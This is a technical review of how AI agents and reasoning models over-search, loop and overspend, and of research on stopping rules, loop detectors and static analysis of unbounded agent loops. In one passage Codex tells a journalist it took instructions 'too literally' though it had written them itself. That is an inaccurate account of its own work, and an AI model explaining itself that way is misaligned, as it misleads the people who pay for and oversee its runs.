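One experiment varied the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Combined accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions was 57.4% with no searches, 60.85% with a limit of three and 60.05% with a limit of nineteen. Raising the limit from three to nineteen nearly doubled the cost per correct response, from 4,661 to 9,120, without improving accuracy. These costs are comparable only within one experiment, since the main comparison reports about 1,020 for the same model with a limit of ten.

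Most of the models made short runs. The researchers tested how many searches the models had needed by taking questions they had got right, removing searches from the end of each run and asking for the answer again. Six models had averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. The excess was mostly one unnecessary search rather than a long loop. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, a dedicated deep research system, used far more tokens, at about 38,900 per correct response, 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search.

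### Questions that have no answer

Half of the 1,188 questions in this study have no proper answer. Some concern unknown facts, such as the winner of the 2030 football World Cup. Others contain a false premise, such as that tigers lay eggs, or leave out something essential, such as which Georgia the user means when asking for its capital. The other half are answerable questions chosen to be similar in length and subject.

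Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. It also lowered the average rate at which the models declined unanswerable questions, from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall, and the average for the other eight dropped by only about 2.5 points. The models did worst on questions with missing context, declining only 22% of them when they could search.

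For most models, the most expensive outcome was trying to answer a question that has no answer. The cost per correct response also rose 3.6-fold when the researchers replaced current Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages. Moving o4-mini from low to high reasoning effort nearly tripled its cost, but raised its accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.5 points and lowered its rate of correct refusals by 1.2 points.

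An unanswerable question can keep an agent searching because few documents mention that the answer is unknown. Only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for these questions suggested that there was no answer. The models declined to answer 89–99% of the time when every retrieved document suggested this, compared with 16–20% when none did. The questions were different in the two cases, so the documents may not explain the whole difference.

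GPT-4o-mini was also less likely to decline an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones. After a series of unanswerable questions, its refusal rate stayed stable or rose slightly.

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies on six models:

| Remedy | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct refusals | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction that declining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
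| Examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Assessing first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Adding documents that explain why there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The three prompt changes raised the rate of correct refusals by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points. The added documents helped less, possibly because the search tool ranked them too low or because other documents outnumbered them.

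Xie and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold for over-searching fits every use. A casual conversation needs a quick answer, while a medical diagnosis can justify many more searches if they lower the risk of error. They add that over-searching is a less meaningful concept in legal research, which demands exhaustive coverage. But a long search isn't necessarily thorough. On LegalSearch, Soudani and colleagues' controller cut Tongyi-DR's searches from 53.8 to 22.8, while its recall rose from 52.2% to 56.5%.

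### Ending a search when its results lose value

A designer can also use a stopping rule to train the agent, and then remove the rule. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* does this with a system called DeepControl. It gives each search a utility between 0 and 1:

U = 0.5 × novelty + 0.5 × effectiveness

Novelty here depends on meaning. The system compares each retrieved passage with the five most similar passages from earlier searches and subtracts their average similarity from 1. Effectiveness measures how much the new evidence raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If S is the average log-probability per token of that answer, then

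effectiveness = (rise in S − 0.3) / (3.0 − 0.3)

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. When utility stays below 0.2 for two searches in a row, the system sends the agent a message to stop searching. An invented run shows how the two parts combine:

| Search | Novelty | Rise in S | Effectiveness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
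| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

A rule based on novelty alone might have ended the run after the second search, even though that search helped as much as the first. In the actual runs, too, novelty fell quickly after the first search while later evidence still made the correct answer more probable. The rule in this example stops the agent after the fourth search.

The rule needs the correct answer to calculate effectiveness, so it can't work in this form on a live question. If an agent tries to answer too early, the system can also tell it to search once more. During training, the system applies these controls in 90% of practice runs at first, then in 50%, 20% and finally none, when the agent has to decide for itself whether to keep searching.

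With a model of 3 billion parameters, this produced an average score of 41.1% over seven question sets. Training without the messages about stopping and continuing gave 38.0%, and training without any of the system's controls gave 30.3%. Compared with the version trained without controls, the agent made fewer searches on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, but more on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from two paragraphs, so it had not simply learned to search less.

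The researchers also tested whether the agent stopped at the right moment. On HotpotQA, it scored 40.2%. Forcing it to search once more reduced the score to 38.1%, and removing its last search reduced it to 29.4%. On average, the agent had learned to stop close to the best point. But it made only 2.4 searches per HotpotQA question, so the result is weak evidence about runs of fifty rounds or more.

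Another version of DeepControl does not need to be given the correct answers. It measures how far new evidence shifts the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and whether it makes the model more certain. This version scored 37.3%, compared with 32.5% for the better of two Search-R1 models of the same size, which were trained to search without such controls. However, a misleading document can also shift the probabilities and make the model more certain.

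### What the signals miss

A round with zero novelty returned no new documents, so it can't have found a new relevant one. High novelty doesn't prove that a round found anything relevant, since the query about Turkish actresses returned five new documents, none of them relevant. Document novelty also counts two copies of the same press release as different if they are separate documents.

DeepControl's utility compares meanings, so it should detect that the second press release is repetitive, but it doesn't require new material to be relevant. If novelty stays at 0.4 or above, utility never falls below 0.2, even when effectiveness is zero. An agent that kept finding new but irrelevant material could then search indefinitely. Whether this happens depends on how similar the system rates unrelated passages. Multiplying novelty by effectiveness would prevent this, because utility would be zero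 whenever effectiveness was, but when the researchers tried it, the average score fell from 41.1% to 38.9%. Multiplication also assigns low utility to evidence that repeats familiar material but settles the answer.

Coverage should reveal when new documents are irrelevant, but only if the list of requirements is good. BrowseComp-Plus questions state their requirements, while for NeuCLIR and LegalSearch a language model had to write the list. Soudani and colleagues compare four agents in detail, and all four had lower recall on those two datasets when the controller used coverage.

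Coverage also stays incomplete when the available documents can't satisfy one of the requirements. Tongyi-DR had to identify an actor from several clues, one of which depended on where the director of his first film had studied. The documents didn't contain that fact. The agent had already identified Edward Norton, but it spent about 30 more rounds rewording its query about the director, while the controller kept suggesting new approaches. It answered correctly after 63 rounds, compared with 32 without the controller.

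*Don't Stop Early* (2026) proposes that before each research step, the agent define what evidence would be enough, then search until it finds that evidence. This should reduce premature answers, but a requirement that no document can meet would cause the same loop, so the agent must also be allowed to give up on it.

The two query signals can also mislead. Diverse queries can return the same documents, as in the earlier bridge example, and a good query for a multi-step question may have little in common with the question itself. To find a short film by an unnamed Asian director, Tongyi-DR sensibly searched for the birth details of Nuhash Humayun, whose name doesn't appear in the question.

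That run also shows the danger of stopping during a final check. By round 13, the agent had found the film, *Lipstick*, and was checking whether the director had made another film about bullying. Only one of the five results was new, and the controller ended the run. The agent's final response did not name the film, so it counted as wrong. Without the controller, the agent had answered correctly after 37 rounds.

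An agent can also find the decisive document after many unproductive searches. In the Edward Norton run, the agent spent much of its first 24 rounds on the wrong towns, and round 24 returned nothing new. The controller then suggested Columbia, Maryland, and the next search found a page about Norton's grandfather, who had built Columbia. The signals at round 24 could have justified stopping just before the search that led to the answer.

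### How much waste a detector can remove

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) compares how many searches could be avoided with how many a trained detector avoided. It tests Search-R1, the search-trained model from the failing-tool experiment, this time with working search and a limit of four searches per question. In a first test on 200 HotpotQA questions, 27.3% of searches were made when a side model could already answer correctly from the evidence collected. The extra searching did harm on ten questions, where an earlier answer was right but the final one was wrong. A perfect detector could have removed a quarter of all searches without losing any correct answers.

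Luo then trained a small model to judge whether the evidence was sufficient and what was missing. On 800 new questions, the model reduced searches by only 3.7%, while accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. It stopped 69 runs early, and in 27 of them the evidence did not yet produce the right answer. Most of these 27 mistakes did not turn a right answer into a wrong one, often because Search-R1 would have failed anyway.

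An earlier version, trained only to decide whether the evidence was sufficient, ranked good stopping points better than the untrained model did but stopped so readily that accuracy fell by 5 points. A detector's first false alarm ends the run, so it must avoid false alarms in every round until the evidence is complete. With an independent 2% chance of a false alarm in each round, it has a 45% chance of ending a useful 30-round search too soon. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces that to about 1%. In practice, the benefit is smaller because poor rounds tend to occur in a row, as they did while Tongyi-DR was looking for the right town.

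## Reasoning models that repeat their own thoughts

A language model can fall into an investigation loop even without a search tool or other outside contact. Before answering, reasoning models work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought. This resembles an investigation because each line can add something new, such as an intermediate result. In a loop, the model stops producing new results and repeats the same lines until it reaches its output limit.

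### How a model gets stuck in its own text

The model generates one token at a time. At each step, it takes the question and everything it has generated so far as input, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program running the model picks one and adds it to the input for the next step.

A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If the model gives token i a probability p_i, the program picks it at temperature T with probability

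p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the program samples each token using the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at zero the program always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

Low temperatures can turn a slight preference into a loop. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to repeating its last sentence and 0.4 to writing the next step of a proof, and these probabilities stay the same after each repeat. If we treat each sentence as a single choice, the chance of ten repeats in a row is 0.6% at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the probability of each repeat rises to 0.88 and the chance of ten in a row to 29%. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the more likely option, so it repeats the sentence forever.

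### Small models, hard problems and imperfect copies

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine reasoning models with publicly available weights on 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word fragments appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, every model looped:

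| Model | Share of responses that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Looping became rarer as the temperature rose, and smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. The two Phi-4 models were the exception. They looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated that they would now produce it in plain text.

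The clearest evidence about the cause comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on text written by a larger "teacher". The OpenThinker3 models trained on chains of thought by QwQ-32B. A perfect copy would loop as often as its teacher, but the smaller student looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what the student learned are a key cause of looping.

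### When restating is easier than progress

OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on an AIME problem about pairing twelve letters into six words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order. The task was to find the probability that the last word on the sorted list contains G. The model correctly counted the pairings, but then kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order and never moved on.

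The researchers cut the text where this final loop began and had both models continue from there with greedy decoding. The student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a useful insight.

Pipis and colleagues explain such loops by how some steps are harder to learn than others. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. If the student has not learned to distinguish the correct step from the other candidates, its best fit to the teacher's text splits the 0.7 equally among all n of them. Restating is easy to imitate, so it keeps its probability of 0.3. With two candidates, each gets 0.35 and greedy decoding still picks one of them,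 but with three, each gets only 0.23 and greedy decoding always restates the fact.

To test this, the researchers trained small models from scratch to find a path through a graph. The start leads to a hub with five outgoing paths, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, a walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A model that learned this perfectly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding. But only the choice at the hub is hard to learn, and a model that hasn't learned it should split the 0.7 among the five paths, giving each about 0.14, less than the 0.3 for going back.

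The trained models often went back and forth between the start and the hub, as predicted. They reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy runs, although picking a path at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. When the paths were shorter, the correct choice was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

Raising the temperature reduced the looping, but the model still hadn't learned which path to take. In a version where the training examples also included exploration of wrong paths, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at a temperature of 1. Its runs averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

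### Restarts that repeat the same mistake

A second AIME problem produced a different loop. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake about five more times.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern with another version of the graph, in which the walker picks any of the five paths with equal probability, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. The models learned these probabilities almost correctly, giving each path roughly 0.2. But their small errors tended to make the same paths slightly more likely on every return to the start, and greedy decoding always picks the most likely path. On average, the model took its most-visited path 11.8 times in a run, and it reached the goal 44% of the time.

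The models' second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never selects that path, so the models weren't just copying their earlier choices.

Here a higher temperature raised accuracy to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the runs were as short as the teacher's. A temperature above zero can therefore make up for small errors, but when the errors are large the model still takes many unnecessary steps. Changing the training examples so that the walker slightly favoured paths it hadn't tried also worked. The trained model then never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

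Repetition can also reinforce itself. In the first graph task, the researchers replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that loop forever between the start and the hub. This barely affected the model at the beginning of a run. But once the model had gone back several times, the probability that it would go back again rose towards 1. The two AIME loops showed a similar rise in confidence.

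A history of repetition may trap even a better model. OpenThinker3-1.5B escaped its first loop on the divisibility problem, then got stuck rechecking the same sums. QwQ-32B had escaped the first loop in all five attempts, but it got stuck in all five attempts that continued from this later point.

The graph tasks show that these mechanisms can cause loops, but they don't show how much each contributes in real models, where the possible next steps are much harder to define and count. Pipis and colleagues also corrected an error in how training handled padding and retrained the graph models, which changed some of the figures but not the main conclusions.

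### LoopBench

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems intended to provoke loops, with 100 problems of each of seven types. Three types require long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are Tower of Hanoi puzzles, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. The model is instructed to write out every step.

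The researchers distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a block of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. For example, gpt-oss-20B had to calculate 1 ÷ 193 to 250 decimal places. It correctly worked out that the digits repeat every 192 places, but its written answer repeated a much shorter, incorrect cycle. In a statement loop, the model repeats a block of sentences.

LoopBench provoked far more loops than ordinary tests did. At a temperature of 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of its problems, while no model looped on more than 10% of the 2025 AIME problems. Five of the models show how the two kinds of loop respond to temperature. Each cell gives the rate of numerical loops, then statement loops:

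| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6%; 61.4% | 17.1%; 44.9% | 14.9%; 3.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4%; 45.4% | 14.0%; 36.0% | 11.4%; 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.3%; 10.3% | 18.9%; 10.4% | 8.6%; 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.4%; 7.6% | 26.4%; 4.3% | 18.0%; 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 19.7%; 33.4% | 27.8%; 13.4% | 38.9%; 9.0% |

Statement loops became rare at a temperature of 1, but numerical loops persisted, and they doubled in Phi-4-reasoning. The higher-temperature settings also allowed sampling from more candidate tokens, so temperature may not explain the whole change.

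At a temperature of 0.6, numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, but statement loops occurred in less than 3% of responses from models without reasoning training. Chains of thought contain many restatements and fresh starts, which may make them more likely to loop.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and a model's size or whether it was distilled, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Part of the disagreement disappears when the two kinds of loop are counted separately. At a temperature of 0.6, statement loops fell from 10.4% with Qwen3-8B to 4.3% with Qwen3-32B, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. The AIME experiment would mostly have caught statement loops, because its problems rarely require hundreds of digits. The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped on 15.4% of LoopBench, about half as often as Qwen3-8B, so distillation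 doesn't always increase looping.

The study's closed models, all from 2025, did better. With their reasoning modes on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, and each had only two statement loops in 700 problems. No comparable loop rates seem to be public for the frontier models of 2026, though their developers may have measured them.

At least one developer still trained its models specifically to avoid loops. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six models, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, that all went through a short extra training stage for this purpose. This stage finds the token where a loop begins and trains the model to prefer other tokens that it had already ranked as plausible at that point.

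### What happens before the words repeat

Statement loops often begin when a model can't reach an answer it will accept. In one puzzle, twelve people make claims about who is lying. Qwen3-32B found two solutions but expected only one. It repeatedly concluded that it must have made a mistake, looked for another approach and found the same two solutions. Both solutions satisfy all twelve claims, so the model could have given both and stopped.

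Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 others and found that words that begin sentences, such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe", were most frequent, and received the most attention, just before the repetition started. Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

The model also starts repeating ideas before it repeats exact words. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text) over each sentence, then sorted the sentences into 200 groups with similar states. Before the exact repetition began, the model was already cycling through the same few groups in different words.

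They attribute the persistence of loops to the model attending mostly to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent text consists of repetitions, they attract more attention, which makes another repetition more likely. The model's uncertainty about the next token then falls almost to zero. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes loops as a self-reinforcing state that is hard to escape.

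These measurements show that attention changes as a loop develops, but not that the change causes the loop. Experiments that alter attention provide better evidence of causation. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) shifted abnormal attention back towards its normal pattern while the model was writing. This reduced the loop rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, in tests that included prompts designed to cause runaway reasoning.

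### Predicting a loop from hidden states

Duan and colleagues also tried to predict statement loops before any text repeats. They trained a simple classifier that turns a sentence's average hidden state into a score x, where a higher score means that the state looks more like one from a loop. A running total then accumulates scores that are higher than usual:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

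Suppose r is 0, the threshold is 3 and the alarm needs three sentences with totals above the threshold. Scores of −1, 2, −1, 1, 2, 1 and 2 give totals of 0, 2, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, so the alarm goes off at the seventh sentence. The isolated high score at the second sentence is not enough to set it off.

Once a loop had started, the classifier could tell it from normal reasoning with at least 98% accuracy. Predicting loops was much harder. Across eight models, the alarm caught 64–76% of loops before they began, with an average lead of 37 to 51 sentences, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also went off in 24–34% of responses that never looped. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger the alarm, it caught 72–86% of loops, but the false-alarm rate rose to 40–62%.

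The false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use, although Duan and colleagues describe it as low. Their test sets contained similar numbers of looping and normal responses. If only 50 of 1,000 responses would loop, then at the average detection rate of 73% and false-alarm rate of 29%, the alarm would catch about 37 loops and interrupt about 276 normal responses, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

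### Reading the text or reading the model

A detector that reads only the text works with any model whose chain of thought is visible, but it can't detect exact repetition until the repetition has begun. This delay often wastes few tokens. If a 100-token passage starts repeating at token 5,000 and would otherwise repeat until the 30,000-token limit, a detector that waits for three repetitions can end the loop at about token 5,300, saving about 24,700 tokens. An alarm 1,700 tokens before the loop would save only about 2,000 more.

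An early alarm may still help the model recover. When Duan and colleagues detected a statement loop, they inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. The model then finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in an average of 71% of cases when the instruction came after three repetitions, and 76% when it came after an early alarm. These figures count all finished responses, whether or not the answers were correct.

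Text detectors work poorly when the model never repeats itself exactly. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model with 31 billion parameters that spent thousands of tokens trying to recall the title of one television episode, and even wrote that it was looping. Some of these runs settle into a fixed phrase that a detector can catch, but others keep apologising and starting over in new words. Blocking repeated text doesn't help here, because the model still lacks the fact it is trying to recall.

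Hidden states can reveal some of these loops, but reading them requires access to the model's internals. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) checks the hidden state at the blank line after each chunk of reasoning, where it found distinct patterns when a model was stuck. It counts exact repeats, slight variations and endless lists of cases as loops, and estimates that such text used more than 55% of the tokens on a set of difficult science questions. When it detects a loop, it cuts off the useless text and has the model generate a new ending.

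Zhang and colleagues use attention to distinguish useful reflection, excessive reflection, exact loops and direct answers. Their classifier scored 89.8% on a standard accuracy measure, but one of its three inputs is the length of the text so far, so its score may partly reflect the fact that stuck responses are long. The classifier also runs only when the length reaches a power of two, so a loop that starts just after 8,192 tokens can continue undetected until 16,384.

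### Repetition that serves a purpose

Careful reasoning also repeats itself, so a text detector needs a fairly strict threshold. Pipis and colleagues tried a looser rule that counted a response as a loop if any sequence of 10 words or word fragments appeared 10 times. This raised the measured loop rate for QwQ-32B from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were harmless, such as solutions that reused a long algebraic expression.

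Even a strict rule can flag a correct answer. One LoopBench problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 decimals are zeros. For a model that writes one digit per token, the correct answer would count as a numerical loop.

Checking a calculation twice is far below either threshold, and it can be worthwhile only if the second check could catch an error the first one missed. On the divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated the same reasoning and reached the same contradiction. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites an analysis in which models spent much of their reasoning confirming earlier results and rarely caught an error. Suppressing these checks cut token use by 20.3%.

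Designers can also discourage repetition as the program picks each token. The usual penalties make any token less likely once it has appeared. Weidmann and Roush (2026) report in *Don't Repeat Yourself* that penalties strong enough to stop loops also damage formatting and fluency. Their DRY method penalises a token only if it would continue an exact copy of an earlier passage. On models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, it roughly halved the loop rate without lowering scores on three standard tests, including one of school mathematics.

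*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) found that DRY did more harm, lowering reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 percentage points in its tests. The loss came from the part of the penalty that depends on the length of the copied passage. A solution that carries a long equation from one line to the next would incur this penalty. Replacing this part with one based on a count avoided the loss of accuracy, and only 1 of 1,800 structured outputs still ran to the limit. However, models produced fewer new items when writing lists.

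## Agent software without a limit, and detectors of repeated actions

A reasoning model that repeats itself eventually reaches its output limit, but an agent that calls tools may have no such limit, so its loop can continue for as long as someone pays for it. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes such a loop. He had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project after a glitch erased his chats. The agent reviewed the same data over and over on a computer that he could reach only remotely, while he was travelling in Europe with a poor connection. OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of just under $500.

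Codex later told Albergotti that it had taken its instructions "too literally", although it had written those instructions itself. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause. The bill grew because his account bought more credit whenever it ran out, and he had never set a limit on how often.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that made more than 15,000 calls to online services in under an hour, with no attacker involved. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions. The agent made more than four calls per second, at an average of about $3.33 each. The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security specialists.

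*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives a second-hand account of what triggered the loop. The agent found a corrupted record in a ledger, its formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. Churchill argues that a spending alert would have come too late, and that the software should have checked a limit before every paid call.

### Limits on steps, time and money

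The three usual limits would have had very different effects on the accounting agent. If its calls were evenly spaced and equally expensive, a limit of 50 calls would have ended the run at about $167, and a limit of $100 would have ended it after 30 calls. A ten-minute limit would still have allowed it to spend more than $8,000.

A time limit is more useful than a step or money limit when a tool hangs, because an agent waiting for a reply uses neither steps nor money. A step limit controls how often the agent acts, but a single step can start an expensive job. A money limit controls the bill directly, provided the harness checks it before each call and reserves the most the call could cost. Otherwise, twenty agents sharing a budget can check it at the same moment, each find enough for one call, and together spend that amount twenty times.

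Limits on separate parts of a system also multiply. Suppose an agent may take 20 turns, each turn can start another agent that may also take 20 turns, and the harness attempts a failing run up to five times. The agents started this way can take up to 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 turns in total. A single budget shared by all the agents avoids this.

Major agent frameworks provide step limits. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. But developers can leave a limit out, disable it or attach it to the wrong part of the program.

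### What counts as an effective bound

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou and colleagues look for these mistakes in program code before anyone runs it. They count a limit as effective only if it restricts the path that repeats. Suppose an agent may take ten turns to write an answer, and an evaluator sends every unsatisfactory answer back for another attempt. The ten-turn limit ends each attempt, but nothing limits the number of attempts.

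A loop that has an exit may still run without limit, because reaching the exit may depend on what the model writes. An outsider could exploit this by giving the agent a document or web address that keeps causing errors and retries.

Their analyser, IAL-Scan, searches for loops without an effective bound in several steps:

1. It reads the project's Python files and records the loops, model calls, tool calls, limits and exits, as well as any data that grows over time, such as a message history.
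2. It adds connections that the agent framework creates behind the scenes. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it, so no line of the project calls the tool directly. IAL-Scan includes descriptions of eight frameworks for this purpose.
3. It builds a graph whose nodes are loops, costly calls, growing data and the parts of the program that contain them. Arrows show how a run can pass from one node to another.
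4. It looks for groups of nodes in which a path leads from every node to every other, or a single node with an arrow back to itself. These are the feedback paths. It ignores exits at this stage, because an exit shows only that a run might leave.
5. It keeps the feedback paths that an agent can actually enter and that lead to costly calls or growing data. For each, it works out what controls the repetition and whether an effective bound covers it.
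6. A language model, GPT-5.5, reads the relevant code and can dismiss a candidate, but only for a reason that the code supports.

### A loop in bisheng

One of the loops was in bisheng, an open-source project, in a function that sends requests to models from the company Moonshot. In simplified form, the code is:

```
 1  finish_reason = None
 2  while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
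 3      result = call_model(messages)
 4      finish_reason = result.finish_reason
 5      for call in result.tool_calls:
 6          if call.name == "web_search":
 7              messages.append(result.message)
 8              messages.append(call.arguments)
 9          else:
10              break
11  return result
```

Line 1 sets the finish reason to an empty value, so the loop on line 2 always runs at least once. Line 3 sends the conversation to the model, and line 4 stores the reason the response ended. If the model requested a tool, that reason is "tool_calls".

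Line 5 goes through the requested tools. For a web search, lines 7 and 8 add the model's message and the details of the search to the conversation. The program then returns to line 2, finds that the reason is still "tool_calls", and sends the longer conversation to the model. The program has no limit on rounds or time, so it reaches line 11 only when the model returns a different reason for finishing.

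The break on line 10 exits only the inner loop that begins on line 5. Suppose the model's first request is for some other tool. The program then adds nothing to the conversation, returns to line 2 and sends the model the same input again. With greedy decoding, the model would normally make the same request each time, and the outer loop would never end.

When an agent repeats web searches, the conversation grows and the model has more to read each round. If every round adds 1,000 tokens and the model reads the whole conversation each time, it reads 55,000 tokens over ten rounds and 5.05 million, about 92 times as many, over a hundred. The conversation may eventually exceed the model's input limit, but this ends the run only if the harness doesn't shorten the text and try again.

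### What the analyser found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. The scan produced 340 candidates, which the language model narrowed to 74 reports. The researchers confirmed 68 of these as infinite agentic loops, in 47 projects. The other six had a limit that IAL-Scan did not recognise, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was retrying without a limit. One program, LiteRAG, prompts a model for a plan, ignores any error in reading the reply, and prompts again until it gets a readable one. An assistant from NVIDIA also retries without a limit. When the model returns an empty response, the assistant adds a message requesting real output and calls the model again. Another 16 cases involved repeated tool calls, and 14 involved agents that could message each other without a limit on turns.

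The researchers confirmed the loops by reading the code, so a confirmed case is a program that could run forever but may not have done so. The affected projects make up only 0.7% of those tested, but IAL-Scan probably missed some.

To estimate how many loops IAL-Scan missed, the researchers used two other methods based on GPT-5.5, one of them the Codex coding agent. They reviewed 239 places in the code that only these methods had flagged and found seven real loops. If IAL-Scan missed no others, it found 68 of 75, or 91%. The true share could be much lower, because the researchers ran the comparison only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found candidates, not on the other 6,285. The other methods also missed many loops. Of the 68 confirmed loops that IAL-Scan found, Codex found 50 and the second method found 23.

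Without the framework descriptions, the number of reports rose from 74 to 276, but these included only 61 of the 68 confirmed loops. The language model's review also varied between runs, keeping 64 and 60 of the 68 in two repetitions on the same candidates.

Hou and colleagues deliberately exclude runs that make no progress in ways the code doesn't show. Detecting those requires watching the run itself.

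### Rules that watch a run

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that examines everything since the user's last message. It considers the agent stuck in any of these cases:

- The same action produces the same result at least four times.
- The same action leads to an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without input from the user or meaningful progress.
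- The agent alternates between two pairs of action and result for at least six cycles.
- The agent keeps getting errors because the conversation is too long for the model.

A rule that counts only consecutive repeats can miss a loop with other actions in between. Suppose an agent reads a file, lists a folder, reads the file, runs a search and reads the file again. No action is repeated back to back, so the longest streak is one. A sliding window solves this by counting repeats among the last few actions. zeptoclaw, a small personal assistant program, keeps the last eight actions and uses a threshold of three, so the third reading of the file would meet the threshold.

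OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, counts how many times a model repeats a tool call with the same inputs. Calls to other tools don't reset the count, but a change in the tool's inputs does. If the model makes five identical calls at once, they count as one, because a repeat counts only when the model has seen the result and tried the same call again.

Alternation needs a separate rule. The developer blog drewstone gives the example of an agent that opens a menu on a web page, closes it by clicking elsewhere and opens it again. If h(t) is a hash of the page at step t, meaning a short code calculated from its contents, the rule is

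h(t) = h(t−2) = h(t−4) and h(t−1) = h(t−3)

The hashes A, B, A, B, A satisfy this rule at the fifth step, but they would never satisfy a rule that requires an unchanged page. Detecting a longer cycle, such as A, B, C, A, B, C, requires comparing each page with the one three steps earlier.

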